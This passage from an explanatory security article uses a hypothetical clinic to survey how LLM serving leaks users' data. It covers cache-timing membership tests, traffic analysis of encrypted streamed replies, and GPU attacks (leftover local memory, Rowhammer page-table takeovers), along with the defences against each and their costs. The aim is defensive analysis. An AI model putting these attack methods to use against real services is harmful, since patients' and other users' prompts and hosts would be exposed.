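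The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen cache miss takes longer than a randomly chosen hit, so 0.5 is chance. It was 0.650 without the artificial traffic and 0.531 when that traffic overlapped with about 61% of the measuring time. With almost constant overlap, it rose slightly to 0.574. The drop also appeared on two machines running vLLM together, but two small trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

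The two findings are compatible because Abu Bakar timed the reply to the probe itself, a signal that Sun and Xiao also found weak. For a 1,024-token text at a quarter or half of capacity, the probe's own reply time gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. Under the same loads, the listeners gave at least 0.98, since time spent in the queue does not affect the step count. Abu Bakar avoids calling contention a defence.

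Heavier load weakens the attackers. At three quarters of capacity, their advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had discarded the victim's text to make room for other requests. An operator who bought more memory to speed up the service would remove that protection.

Some defences assume that server load hides the difference between cache hits and misses. Pennas and colleagues' CacheSolidarity measures whether hits and misses are distinguishable and isolates text only when they are. A server could therefore switch off its protection at a load where attackers can still tell them apart. Sun and Xiao could not test this because the public code lacks the component that decides when to isolate text.

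### The limit on what sharing can give

Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit, because the failure of some defences does not rule out a better one. Suppose one of the clinic's doctors benefits from text that k other accounts have sent, and we replace that text with random tokens in one account at a time. If no membership test has an advantage above ε, each replacement changes what the doctor observes by at most ε. After k replacements, the total change is at most kε, even though no shared text is left and the doctor's benefit is gone.

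If a wait can vary by at most R seconds, sharing the cache shortens a customer's average wait by at most R × k × ε, where k is the number of other accounts and ε is the allowed leak. With ten other accounts, an allowed leak of 1% and waits of no more than three seconds, the most a customer can save is 0.3 seconds on average. If no leak is allowed, customers gain nothing from other people's text, and only the provider can benefit from sharing. The result holds for accounts that stay within their rate limits, however the provider uses customers' identities.

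The bound is much weaker for popular text. With 100 other accounts and the same 1% leak, it allows a saving of three seconds, which is no restriction. The theorem therefore does not rule out a cache that is useful for text sent by thousands of people, such as a widely used template, and leaks only a little about each of them.

One defense, borrowed from cloud storage, shares a cached text between users only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it. An attacker with enough accounts can still reach that number by sending the text from each of them, and then watch for the victim's next request.

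A provider can also eliminate the leakage and still benefit from the cache, without passing the speedup on to customers. The server simulates how its schedule would run if customers could not reuse each other's cached text, and releases each reply at the simulated time. Because the exact duration of the skipped work is unknown, the server has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain a cache hit. These margins accumulate even if no hits occur, and can eventually exceed the cache's savings.

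### Comparing the defences

The simplest protection is a salt, a value that the server mixes into the label of a prompt's first block. Prompts with different salts never match, even if their text is identical. vLLM accepts a salt with each request, so the clinic's gateway could add a different one for each doctor. Sun and Xiao recommend this arrangement because deciding which users to separate requires software that can identify them.

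Giving each doctor a separate salt makes the server repeat work and store extra copies. Suppose the clinic has 30 doctors and 2,000 tokens of standing instructions. Processing the instructions takes roughly 0.13 seconds on the L40S, and each doctor would wait that long once, then again if the server discarded their copy. Memory could matter more. For Llama 3.1 70B, at 320 KiB per token, thirty copies would take about 18 GiB, compared with 0.6 GiB for a single shared copy. The clinic could instead use one salt per department, if doctors in the same department are allowed to see each other's questions.

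SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, shares text selectively. Every new block starts out private. Pattern rules and a small language model then look for personal information, the main model checks the doubtful cases, and the server shares only what passes. This protects a patient's name but not other revealing text. A leaflet about a rare disease contains nothing personal, but a cache hit on it shows that someone at the clinic has been asking about the disease.

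SafeKV can also make a block private again if its pattern of use looks suspicious. Chu and colleagues give contradictory triggers for this, an unusually high ratio of distinct users to hits in one place and a low ratio in another.

CacheSolidarity records which user created each cache block. It allows the first hit from another user, then marks the block and prevents further sharing. This slows an attacker who reconstructs a prompt piece by piece, but a membership test, which checks whether a given prompt is in the cache, needs only the first hit. Sun and Xiao detected that hit with an advantage of about 0.98, even with the protection permanently on. They could also detect the marks, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, so the defence added a second leak.

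*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) looks for attackers by counting how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive text. By default, it answers one continuation at normal speed, then delays that user's replies to match the slower timing of cache misses while the GPU carries on with other work. It cut the success rate of three published attacks from as much as 92.4% to 0.4% or less.

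The colleague with the clinic's form would get one normally timed guess out of 50 against Mirage. But Mirage does not delay requests outside the text it monitors, so listeners should still show when a later guess hits. Sun and Xiao did not evaluate Mirage, but their argument applies to any defence that delays only suspicious replies.

| Defence | What another user can still learn | Reported cost |
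|---|---|---|
| Separate salt for each user | Nothing through the cache | First token 2% to 39% slower on two Llama 2 models (Chu and colleagues); 44% to 46% slower on a 14B model (Yan and Zhang) |
| SafeKV | Whether someone sent a text that the detector passed | First token 12% slower than with full sharing on a 235B model, against 50% for separate caches |
| CacheSolidarity | Whether someone sent a text, on the first try | Up to 30% lower latency than separate caches |
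| Mirage | One guess per account, and probably more through listeners | Within 1.5% on public text; 418 milliseconds instead of about 150 once it suspects an attack |

The overheads were measured on different models and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They also depend on how much text users have in common. In one collection of conversations, Chu and colleagues measured a reuse rate of 31% within a user's own prompts and 9% between users. In a collection of task prompts, the rates were zero and 63%, so giving each user a separate cache would have eliminated all reuse. A clinic where everyone shares only the standing instructions would gain little from the more elaborate systems.

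### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications add a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. It compares questions by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so an attacker can detect another user's question without guessing its exact wording. A hit also skips the model, which makes the time difference between a hit and a miss larger, between 70 and 450 milliseconds in Yan and Zhang's tests.

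Song and colleagues attacked GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy on one try and 95.4% after five. Yan and Zhang tested whether an attacker could tell which of 40 medical topics a victim had looked up. Without a defence, the attacker was right 96% to 99% of the time when choosing among ten topics and 54% to 62% of the time when choosing among all 40. A version of the Mirage defence that counts how many different subjects a user asks about in quick succession brought both rates close to chance.

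Song and colleagues suggest removing personal details from a question before the cache compares it with others, which added about 4% overhead in their early tests. That hides names, but it could make the cache more likely to give a doctor at the clinic an answer written for another doctor's patient with the same condition. Keeping a separate semantic cache for each patient's record would prevent this, but it would leave few answers to reuse.

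### Requests in the same batch

A salt separates users' caches, but the GPU still processes their requests together. In most models, the calculation for one request does not use another's tokens. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few experts, can be an exception. Under expert-choice routing, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's and change the other user's results. Sun and Xiao cite an attack by Yona and others (2024) that read a victim's prompt in this way. The attacker had to know the model's weights and control the rest of the victim's batch. Anyone can download the weights of an open model like the clinic's, so only the second condition would protect it. The clinic can avoid the problem by choosing a model in which each token selects its own experts, or by never batching two departments'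 requests together, which would leave more of the GPU idle.

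## What encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation

An eavesdropper works only from the size and timing of encrypted packets, the units in which networks carry data. The eavesdropper could be someone on the clinic's Wi-Fi, an employee of its internet provider, or a government agency with access to the provider's network. Unlike a user who times the shared cache, an eavesdropper doesn't need an account on the server or a guess at the text.

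Web browsers encrypt traffic with a protocol called TLS. Its usual ciphers combine the message with an equally long stream of random-looking bytes, then add a short code that lets the receiver detect tampering. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the resulting size as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

where C is a constant. Some other ciphers round each message up to a multiple of 16 bytes, which blurs small differences. The leak is not a fault in TLS, because hiding a message's length means sending extra bytes, and applications seldom ask for that.

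### Token lengths

An eavesdropper can learn little about a document's contents from its total size, but a streamed reply reveals more because the server may send each token in a separate packet. Suppose the assistant replies, "I need more details about your rash." Tokens usually include the space before a word, so the token lengths, including the full stop, are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 characters. If every packet carries 100 bytes of fixed overhead, the eavesdropper sees packets of 101, 105, 105, 108, 106, 105, 105 and 101 bytes, and can subtract 100 from each to get the token lengths.

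In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that the sizes of encrypted packets revealed the length of each token in 11 of 16 services examined, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude. Some services sent the whole reply so far with each new token, but the difference in size between successive packets gave the same information.

Many sentences can fit the same list of token lengths. The phrase "She has a … and a …" has nearly 800,000 completions if the missing nouns have four and five letters. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained language models to translate lengths into English, using replies from a public collection of GPT-4 conversations. They split each list into rough sentences at the one-character tokens, which are almost always punctuation. One model guessed the first sentence, and another guessed each later sentence from its lengths and the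 previous guess. Assistants' predictable habits, such as opening with "Here are some common", made the guessing easier.

The abstract's figures, 29% of responses reconstructed and the topic inferred for 55%, cover only the first sentence or so of 10,000 test replies. For whole replies, the figures were 5.5% and 38%. Both measures depend on a score for how close the guess is in meaning to the real text, where 1 is a perfect match. A score above 0.9 counted as an accurate reconstruction and one above 0.5 as finding the topic. By the second standard, a guess that alcohol harms "sleep patterns" succeeded when the real reply said "liver function". An eavesdropper at the clinic would have learned that the conversation was about alcohol but not which condition the patient had.

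### Timing and speculative decoding

Packet timing can also leak information. Speculative decoding speeds up replies by having a small draft model propose, say, five tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. This saves time because the large model takes about as long to check several tokens as to generate one. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and the process repeats. Text therefore arrives in bursts when it is predictable and more slowly when it is difficult.

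In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) tested what an eavesdropper could learn from patterns in encrypted traffic. On their own server, they tried five efficient inference methods and trained a classifier to tell requests for medical advice from requests for coding help. After ten messages, it was right 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the method. On the ChatGPT website, a classifier using both timing and packet sizes made the same distinction from a single reply with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o, against 50% by chance. It also identified which of ten languages a reply was in about 49% of the time, against 10% by chance.

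Claude 3 Opus's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so at first the timing attack could tell two known prompts apart only 60% of the time. But each token came with about 150 bytes of formatting, so a packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. After Carlini and Nasr corrected for this, accuracy reached 100%.

An attacker's classifier can go out of date when a provider changes its servers. One trained on the first day still worked on Claude a month later. On GPT-3.5, its performance fell suddenly to chance after about a month, and on GPT-4 it declined gradually. To keep the classifier working, the attacker needs fresh examples, which any paying customer can collect.

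Identifying a prompt from a longer list of possibilities is harder, but still possible. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of a study in which an observer had to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Across four kinds of speculative decoding, accuracy was 78% to 100% when the model chose its words with little randomness, and 24% to 99.6% with more. Random guessing would have been right 2% of the time.

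An attacker who can also add text to the prompt can learn more. Carlini and Nasr put a secret number in a prompt and searched for a question about its first digit that the large model usually answered correctly and the draft model did not. With the best question, the delay before the second token revealed, 97.2% of the time, whether the guessed digit was right. The sender of a letter who could also watch the clinic's network would have some of this access, but would need the assistant to answer many different added questions about the same patient.

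### Recognising one topic

The Whisper Leak attack tries to detect a single topic, not to reconstruct the text. McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models hosted by commercial providers, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once. They recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets in every reply, trained classifiers on these records, and tested them on 20 wordings of the money-laundering question not used in training.

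A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the attacker flags those above a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the attacker flags. The main measure, AUPRC, averages precision over all levels of recall. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite, and random guessing would have scored about 50%.

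Packet sizes alone were enough for the attack to work on most models. Putting several tokens in each packet did not reliably prevent it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the classifier still scored 99.1%.

### One conversation in 10,000

Half the conversations in such a test may concern the target topic, but very few of those an internet provider carries would. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a ratio of 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. They report 100% precision for 17 models at 5% to 20% recall, and for eight of those at 50% recall. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, describes this as "no false alarms" but notes that the figures are projections.

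If the classifier has recall r and wrongly flags a fraction f of other conversations, its precision in this setting is

r / (r + 10,000f).

When f is zero, precision is 100% however many conversations the attacker watches. But a test with no false alarms does not prove that f is zero. The paper does not report how many Quora questions it used for testing, though its results suggest about 2,343, a fifth of the total. Four models have a projected precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm in 2,343. A single false alarm can therefore sharply reduce projected precision. For GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's Azure service, precision falls from 100% at 5% recall to 2.3% at 10%.

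If n independent tests produce no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 2,343 tests, that is 0.13%, or 13 false alarms for every 10,000 other conversations, and precision at 10% recall could be below 1%. Even if all 11,716 questions had been test data and none had caused a false alarm, the bound would be about 0.026%, or 2.6 false alarms per 10,000, and precision at 10% recall could be only about 4%.

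The experiment shows that the traffic carries a strong signal about the topic that would be useful to someone watching a small group of likely targets. If one conversation in ten were about the topic, 20% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.13% would still give about 95% precision. The experiment does not show that an internet provider could pick out one conversation in 10,000 without false alarms. Showing that would take a test with several hundred thousand background conversations, including some on closely related subjects, such as tax and banking law, that random Quora questions rarely cover.

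Real attackers could also get better results than this experiment. In tests with 121,111 recordings from one model, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. The researchers did not test conversations with several turns, which give an eavesdropper more data. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack, but passive listening leaves no trace in a provider's logs.

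### Applications that undo the provider's protection

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (*NETECHO*, 2025) examined defences in seven common ways of deploying a model and found full protection only in the large companies' own chatbots. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini grouped tokens and padded their packets, so an observer saw only blocks of several thousand bytes.

Many applications get their replies from a model company's API and pass them on to users. Even if the company groups or pads the tokens, the application's server unpacks them and may send the text to the user's browser one token at a time. An eavesdropper near the user then sees the same pattern as it would without that protection.

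Zhang and colleagues asked LLM applications medical and legal questions, each on one of ten topics, and trained a classifier to identify the topic from the encrypted traffic. They collected the training traffic as ordinary users of the same applications. The classifier identified the topic of 73.0% of the medical questions and 80.7% of the legal ones from the traffic of GPT-4o's API, which usually sent two tokens per packet. For a GPT-based chatbot that sent one token per packet, it identified 92.0% and 89.2%, respectively. Random guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

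They also built NetEcho, a system that tries to recover the text of both the question and the reply. It finds earlier conversations with similar traffic and gives them to a local language model as examples. The model writes a reply using only tokens whose lengths fit the recorded traffic. A second model guesses the question, the attacker sends the guess to the application, and the system compares the new traffic with the victim's. Three rounds on 1,200 conversations took about 150 hours of GPU time, and the attack cost about $55 in API fees.

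NetEcho succeeded on 95% of conversations on average, but success required only 50% similarity to the original. In the medical test, the examples it retrieved scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning to the victim's questions before it reconstructed anything. The questions all followed one template that listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis, so a high score does not show that the attacker learned a particular patient's symptoms.

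A stricter measure counts how many characters must change to turn the attacker's guess into the real text. On a scale where 1 means identical, the retrieved examples scored 0.32 for medical replies. NetEcho raised the score to 0.85 for the chatbot that sent single tokens and 0.47 for GPT-4o's API. Grouping tokens thus hid much of the wording but often failed to hide the topic.

### A benchmark of 60,000 interactions

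These experiments used different services, questions and measures, so their scores can't be used to rank the attacks. In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a common data set in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to ten models, 100 times each, and recorded only the time, size and direction of each packet. The prompts covered six categories, including summarization, code generation and mathematics.

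A classifier identified the model behind a reply 95.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It identified the category of a new prompt from the reply alone 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. The abstract gives 76.7% for this second task, which does not match the detailed results. The classifier mostly confused code with mathematics, whose replies arrived at similar speeds.

The setting favours the attacker. Every prompt belongs to one of the six categories (a "closed world"), so the classifier never has to recognise a conversation about something else. The researchers also assume that the attacker knows where each interaction starts and ends. Each category has only ten prompts, so the results may depend on those particular prompts.

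Pouryousef and colleagues downloaded small models, of roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran them on their own server. The test therefore omits other customers' requests competing for the GPU, the providers' padding and token grouping, and much of the variation on an ordinary internet connection. It shows that the signal exists, but not how much of it would remain in a commercial service.

An attack may perform only slightly worse when the test includes unfamiliar cases. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified which of 50 AI agents a person was using. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.85 when the test contained only those agents and above 0.80 when it also included others. Agents are probably easier to recognise than topics, because searches, file downloads and pauses for tools leave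 larger patterns in the traffic.

### What the defences cost

Padding adds random text to each packet to disguise its size, while batching sends several tokens together. Packet injection mixes fake packets with the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three against versions of GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was unusually hard to protect. Carlini and Nasr proposed a fourth defence, in which the server sends one packet at fixed intervals and an empty one if no token is ready.

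| Defence | Leakage left | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | AUPRC fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | Extra bytes in each packet, no planned delay |
| Batches of five tokens | AUPRC fell from 98.2% to 94.8%; larger falls for most other models | Text appears in groups |
| Packet injection | AUPRC fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic, no planned delay |
| Constant rate | No timing pattern while text is arriving | At 10 ms intervals, 50% to 300% more traffic; at 80 ms, under 10% more and 4 to 13 ms delay per token |

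Batching delays the first token in each group the most. In the benchmark, typical gaps between packets ranged from 19 to 52 milliseconds. If each packet held one token, sending tokens in groups of five would delay the first token in each group by roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds. A constant sending rate has to keep up with the model's speed, or unsent tokens build up on the server.

Padding does not hide timing, so its value depends on how the provider runs the model. In the NetEcho tests, a classifier given only the number of tokens that arrived together did no better than chance on GPT-4o, but identified 73% of medical topics on DeepSeek, which generates several tokens at once. Padding would therefore have hidden the topics of GPT-4o conversations much better than those of DeepSeek conversations. In a simulation, adding 10% fake packets left topic accuracy above 80% in every test, while adding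 enough to double the number of packets cut it to between 12% and 39%.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" to its streamed replies and filled it with random text of varying length, and Azure later did the same. Mistral's parameter "p" has a similar effect. Other providers declined to act or did not answer. The main Whisper Leak results predate these fixes. The NetEcho results for GPT-4o's API may also predate them, because Zhang and colleagues knew of no API provider except Cloudflare that padded its packets.

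Microsoft says its tests showed that the Azure fix reduced the attack to a level that is no longer a practical risk, but the published evidence for this is thin. The attack scored 92.9% on the padded service, close to the 93.4% it scored on the same model without padding in the main experiment. The scores come from different data sets, so they are not strictly comparable, and neither shows how many false alarms an attacker would face after the fix. Providers could settle the question by publishing the false-alarm rate on a large set of ordinary conversations.

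The clinic runs its own server, so it cannot rely on a provider's padding. Its simplest defence is to turn off streaming and send each reply as one message, padded to a standard size. If the model takes 30 milliseconds per token, a doctor would wait nine seconds for a 300-token reply. Alternatively, the gateway could collect the text and send a packet of fixed size every half second. The doctor would see the reply appear in steps, and an eavesdropper would learn only roughly how long the reply took.

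The doctors' browsers should also pad their questions. In the benchmark, the traffic from the user to the model was enough to identify the prompt's category 51.7% of the time, mainly because some kinds of request are longer than others. For example, a question with three letters attached is much larger than a query about a dose. The gateway's connection to the rented GPU server needs the same protection because it carries the same questions and replies across the internet.

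## Isolation between users of the same GPU

Encryption and padding protect a doctor's question on its way to the rented GPU server. The server then decrypts it, and the GPU holds the question and the partial reply unencrypted in its memory. If the cloud company rents the same GPU to other customers, their programs run on the chip that holds this data.

### How customers share a GPU

The simplest arrangement is time slicing, in which programs take turns. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) explain in *LeftoverLocals* that a GPU usually finishes one program before starting the next, because GPU programs are short and interrupting them has a high overhead. One layer of a neural network may be a separate program, so a stranger's program could run between two layers of the clinic's model. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service instead runs several users' programs at once on different parts of the chip. Lin, Yan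 and colleagues (2026) note in *GPUBreach* that the service is used on machines where many containers share a card, while Multi-Instance GPU, which divides the card into partitions, is mainly a feature of data-centre GPUs.

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but relies on the host machine's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, so an intruder has more to break through. A cloud company can use either to separate its customers. But if two customers' programs use the same GPU, their data sits in the same GPU memory, and the GPU and its driver, the software that controls it, have to keep that data apart.

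GPUs have a much shorter history of isolating users than CPUs do. They were first built for graphics, where speed mattered most and a leak seldom had serious consequences. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report by the security company Trail of Bits on a flaw in several makers' GPUs, adds that the hardware and its programming tools changed quickly and that the specifications stayed vague. CPU makers publish volumes on their instruction sets, while Nvidia provides a few short tables. GPUBreach had to modify Nvidia's driver to find out where the driver stored the tables that separate one process's memory from another's.

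### Data left behind by the previous program

A GPU groups its processors into compute units, each with a small, fast scratch area called local memory, where programs keep data they need repeatedly. In January 2024 Trail of Bits disclosed that some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs (CVE-2023-4969). Another user of the machine could copy out whatever the previous program had left there, with fewer than ten lines of code and no special privileges.

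An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so the attacker's program could collect about 5.5 MB each time it ran. While the victim's 7-billion-parameter model answered one query, the leaks added up to about 181 MB. Roughly 80 MB of that was fragments of the model's weights, enough to identify which public model the victim was running.

The attacker then looked for the hidden state, which the model multiplies by its final matrix to score candidates for the next token. The matrix is about 128 MB, too large for local memory, but anyone can download it with the rest of an open model. The hidden state is only about 4 KB, so the attacker could steal all of it, repeat the multiplication and obtain the token. Doing this for each token reproduced the reply, with a few words repeated, missing or replaced by similar ones.

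Sorensen and Khlaaf made the attack easier by replacing the multiplication routine in the victim's copy of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, with one that kept the whole hidden state in local memory, as optimized GPU code often does. They thought a more complicated attack would also work on the original routine but did not demonstrate one.

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google confirmed it on some GPUs from Imagination, which had released a fix in December 2023. By mid-January 2024, Qualcomm had patched some devices and Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked. AMD was still considering what to do. Nvidia and Arm said their devices were not affected, and tests on Intel hardware did not find the leak. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on Nvidia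 GPUs, which may be why Nvidia had already dealt with the problem.

A program can protect itself by overwriting local memory before it ends. However, the compiler, which translates the source code for the GPU, may delete the overwriting step because nothing later in the program uses the result. Few users can check whether this has happened, since the GPU code is usually inside libraries. The theft also leaves no record, so a victim would be unlikely to discover it.

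### Changing memory without touching it

Clearing memory does not stop an attacker who can alter another program's data without accessing it directly. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row, at least every 32 milliseconds for GDDR6, the memory on many graphics and workstation cards. Each time a program opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. If the program opens the row enough times before the next refresh, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, on CPUs for over a decade before they showed it on separate graphics cards.

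Memory makers responded with Target Row Refresh, which tracks rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also open many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the one they are hammering.

Error-correcting code (ECC) adds further protection by storing extra check bits with the data, which the GPU uses to detect and repair changes. On the Nvidia workstation cards that researchers have tested, the GPU appears to keep one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. This lets it correct one flipped bit in the 16 bytes and detect, but not correct, two. Three flips can look like one, in which case the GPU flips a fourth bit by mistake and continues with wrong data. ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, so some cloud companies leave it off.

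A flipped bit does the most damage in a page table, which translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Each process has its own page tables, which keep it out of other processes' memory. If a flip changes an entry so that it points to a page table, the attacker can write new entries and reach any location in the GPU's memory. Each GPU page-table entry also has a field that specifies whether the location is in the GPU's memory or the host computer's. Many computers have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts the parts of the host's memory a device may reach, but on some it is switched off.

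### From a spoiled model to control of the host

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they hammered. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with five bits for the exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip in each of five image-recognition models reduced their accuracy by 56% to 80%.

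The attacker needed an ordinary account that could run programs on the GPU. The victim's data had to share a memory bank with the attacker's, which time slicing can allow, and ECC had to be off. None of the five models was a language model, although the GPUBreach paper cites other work that used flipped bits to make language models easier to jailbreak. At the clinic, a flipped weight would more likely produce obvious nonsense than a believable wrong dose, but the researchers did not test this.

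Three papers in 2026 described attacks on page tables instead of weights. One of them, GPUBreach, used the same card. The attackers filled memory so that the driver placed one of their own page tables on a row with a known weak bit, then hammered the row next to it. This gave them access to the whole GPU. They stole secret keys from an Nvidia encryption library while it was running and copied a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. A check of the model file would not have revealed the change, because the weights were not altered.

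GPUBreach then spread to the host. Nvidia's driver trusts certain data that the GPU is allowed to write. The attackers corrupted this data to make the driver overwrite other parts of the operating system's memory, which gave them root access, meaning full control of the computer. The IOMMU did not prevent this because the GPU wrote only where it had permission. ECC was off during the attack, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that offered the affected kind of card with ECC disabled by default.

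*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) hammered rows on both sides of a target and tested 25 cards. Nearly all the RTX A6000s were vulnerable, so the earlier result did not depend on one defective card. The attack could read and write all of the host's memory. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) corrupted the page directory, the higher-level table that locates the page tables, and also gained root. It showed that the fault affects a popular desktop card, the RTX 3060. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), *GeForge* found 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on the A6000. Both attacks reached the host only with the IOMMU off.

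### Flips that error correction cannot repair

Until the summer of 2026, turning on ECC, as Nvidia recommended, was enough to stop all four attacks, because the attacks produced too few bit flips for two to land often in the same 16 bytes. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of flips enough that ECC is no longer a sufficient defense.

Earlier attacks opened the hammered row about as often as each decoy, so most row openings went to decoys. Repeating requests for the hammered row had not helped, because the GPU often merges them into a single access. GPUThor found when the GPU keeps these requests separate, and that the memory's built-in defence acted only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not at every one as others had assumed. These findings made it possible to open the hammered row up to 6.6 times as often as in the original attack without triggering the defence.

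| Attack | Nvidia cards attacked | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Result | Protection that had to be off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined model accuracy | ECC |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Root on the host | ECC |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Access to all host memory | ECC and IOMMU |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | Root on the host | ECC and IOMMU |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Root on the host | IOMMU for most usable errors, neither for one |

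The GPUThor paper compiled the counts from each team's own results. It lists an average of 94.8 flips per memory bank for Hu and colleagues, who report 129, but the difference is small compared with GPUThor's 14,311. The RTX A5000 was the most vulnerable card, at about 377,000 flips per GB. Blacksmith, a leading attack on ordinary computer memory, has reached 550,000.

More bit flips also make attacks faster. With ECC off, an attack on the A6000 took about a minute, down from 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method, because most of those hours had gone into finding a flip in a useful place.

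The four cards together had 387 places where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three did. The researchers counted these with ECC off, although TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) presents them as errors that occurred with it on. The researchers could test ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other three cards did not let them enable it. On the A6000, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it "corrected" wrongly.

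An uncorrectable error stops every program on these cards and forces a reset. Hammering caused about one such error per hour. Resetting a cloud machine takes about 0.3 hours on average, so continued hammering would make the GPU unavailable roughly 23% of the time. The GPU also replaces the faulty row with a spare. One bank ran out of spares within 18 hours, and the GPU then reported that it was eligible for return to the manufacturer.

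The shutdown after an uncorrectable error takes about 10 milliseconds, and programs can use the corrupted data in the meantime. With the IOMMU off, that was long enough for the attackers to take over the host through a damaged page-table entry. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in a suitable position for this. The wrongly corrected error caused no shutdown and gave the attackers root even with ECC and the IOMMU on. They needed about four days to find usable errors without triggering the GPU's repairs, and under two minutes for the attack itself. They ran this version on a machine with no other users, so it shows that an ordinary account can take over the host, but not that one cloud customer can attack another this way while ECC is on.

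Nvidia recommended combining ECC with isolation in a notice of August 21, 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*. TechRadar reported that there was no patch. Operators can also watch the GPU's count of corrected errors, since hammering produces many, but the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the record of replaced rows misses errors that the GPU corrects wrongly.

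### Data-centre memory and the access an attacker needs

Nobody has yet shown a GPU program causing a Rowhammer bit flip in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Nvidia's main data-centre cards use. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30. GPUThor also found none on the newer Ada workstation and server cards, which use GDDR6. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, lists the Ada generation as affected, but the GPUThor tests do not support this.

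These results are reassuring but do not prove that HBM is immune. Researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips by opening a row about 20,000 times, not many more than GDDR6 needs. The failed attempts on GPUs may therefore mean only that nobody has learned to get past those chips' defences. Nvidia says in its notice that several generations may be affected, including its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs. On the A100 and later server cards, an uncorrectable error stops only the program that hit it, which limits the harm to other customers, but three bit flips can still get past the kind of ECC these cards use.

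All five attacks require the attacker to run a program on the GPU, so someone who can only send prompts to the clinic's assistant cannot carry them out. A malicious model file or a flaw like the one in vLLM's video decoder could let an attacker run such a program. Rowhammer could then give the attacker root access even if the clinic ran vLLM under a restricted account. Sims reported that criminals are not known to have used Rowhammer, which is plausible because easier methods exist. If the clinic rents an A6000, it should still ask for a card that it doesn't share with other customers and confirm that ECC and the IOMMU are on.

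### Escaping a container through the GPU's software

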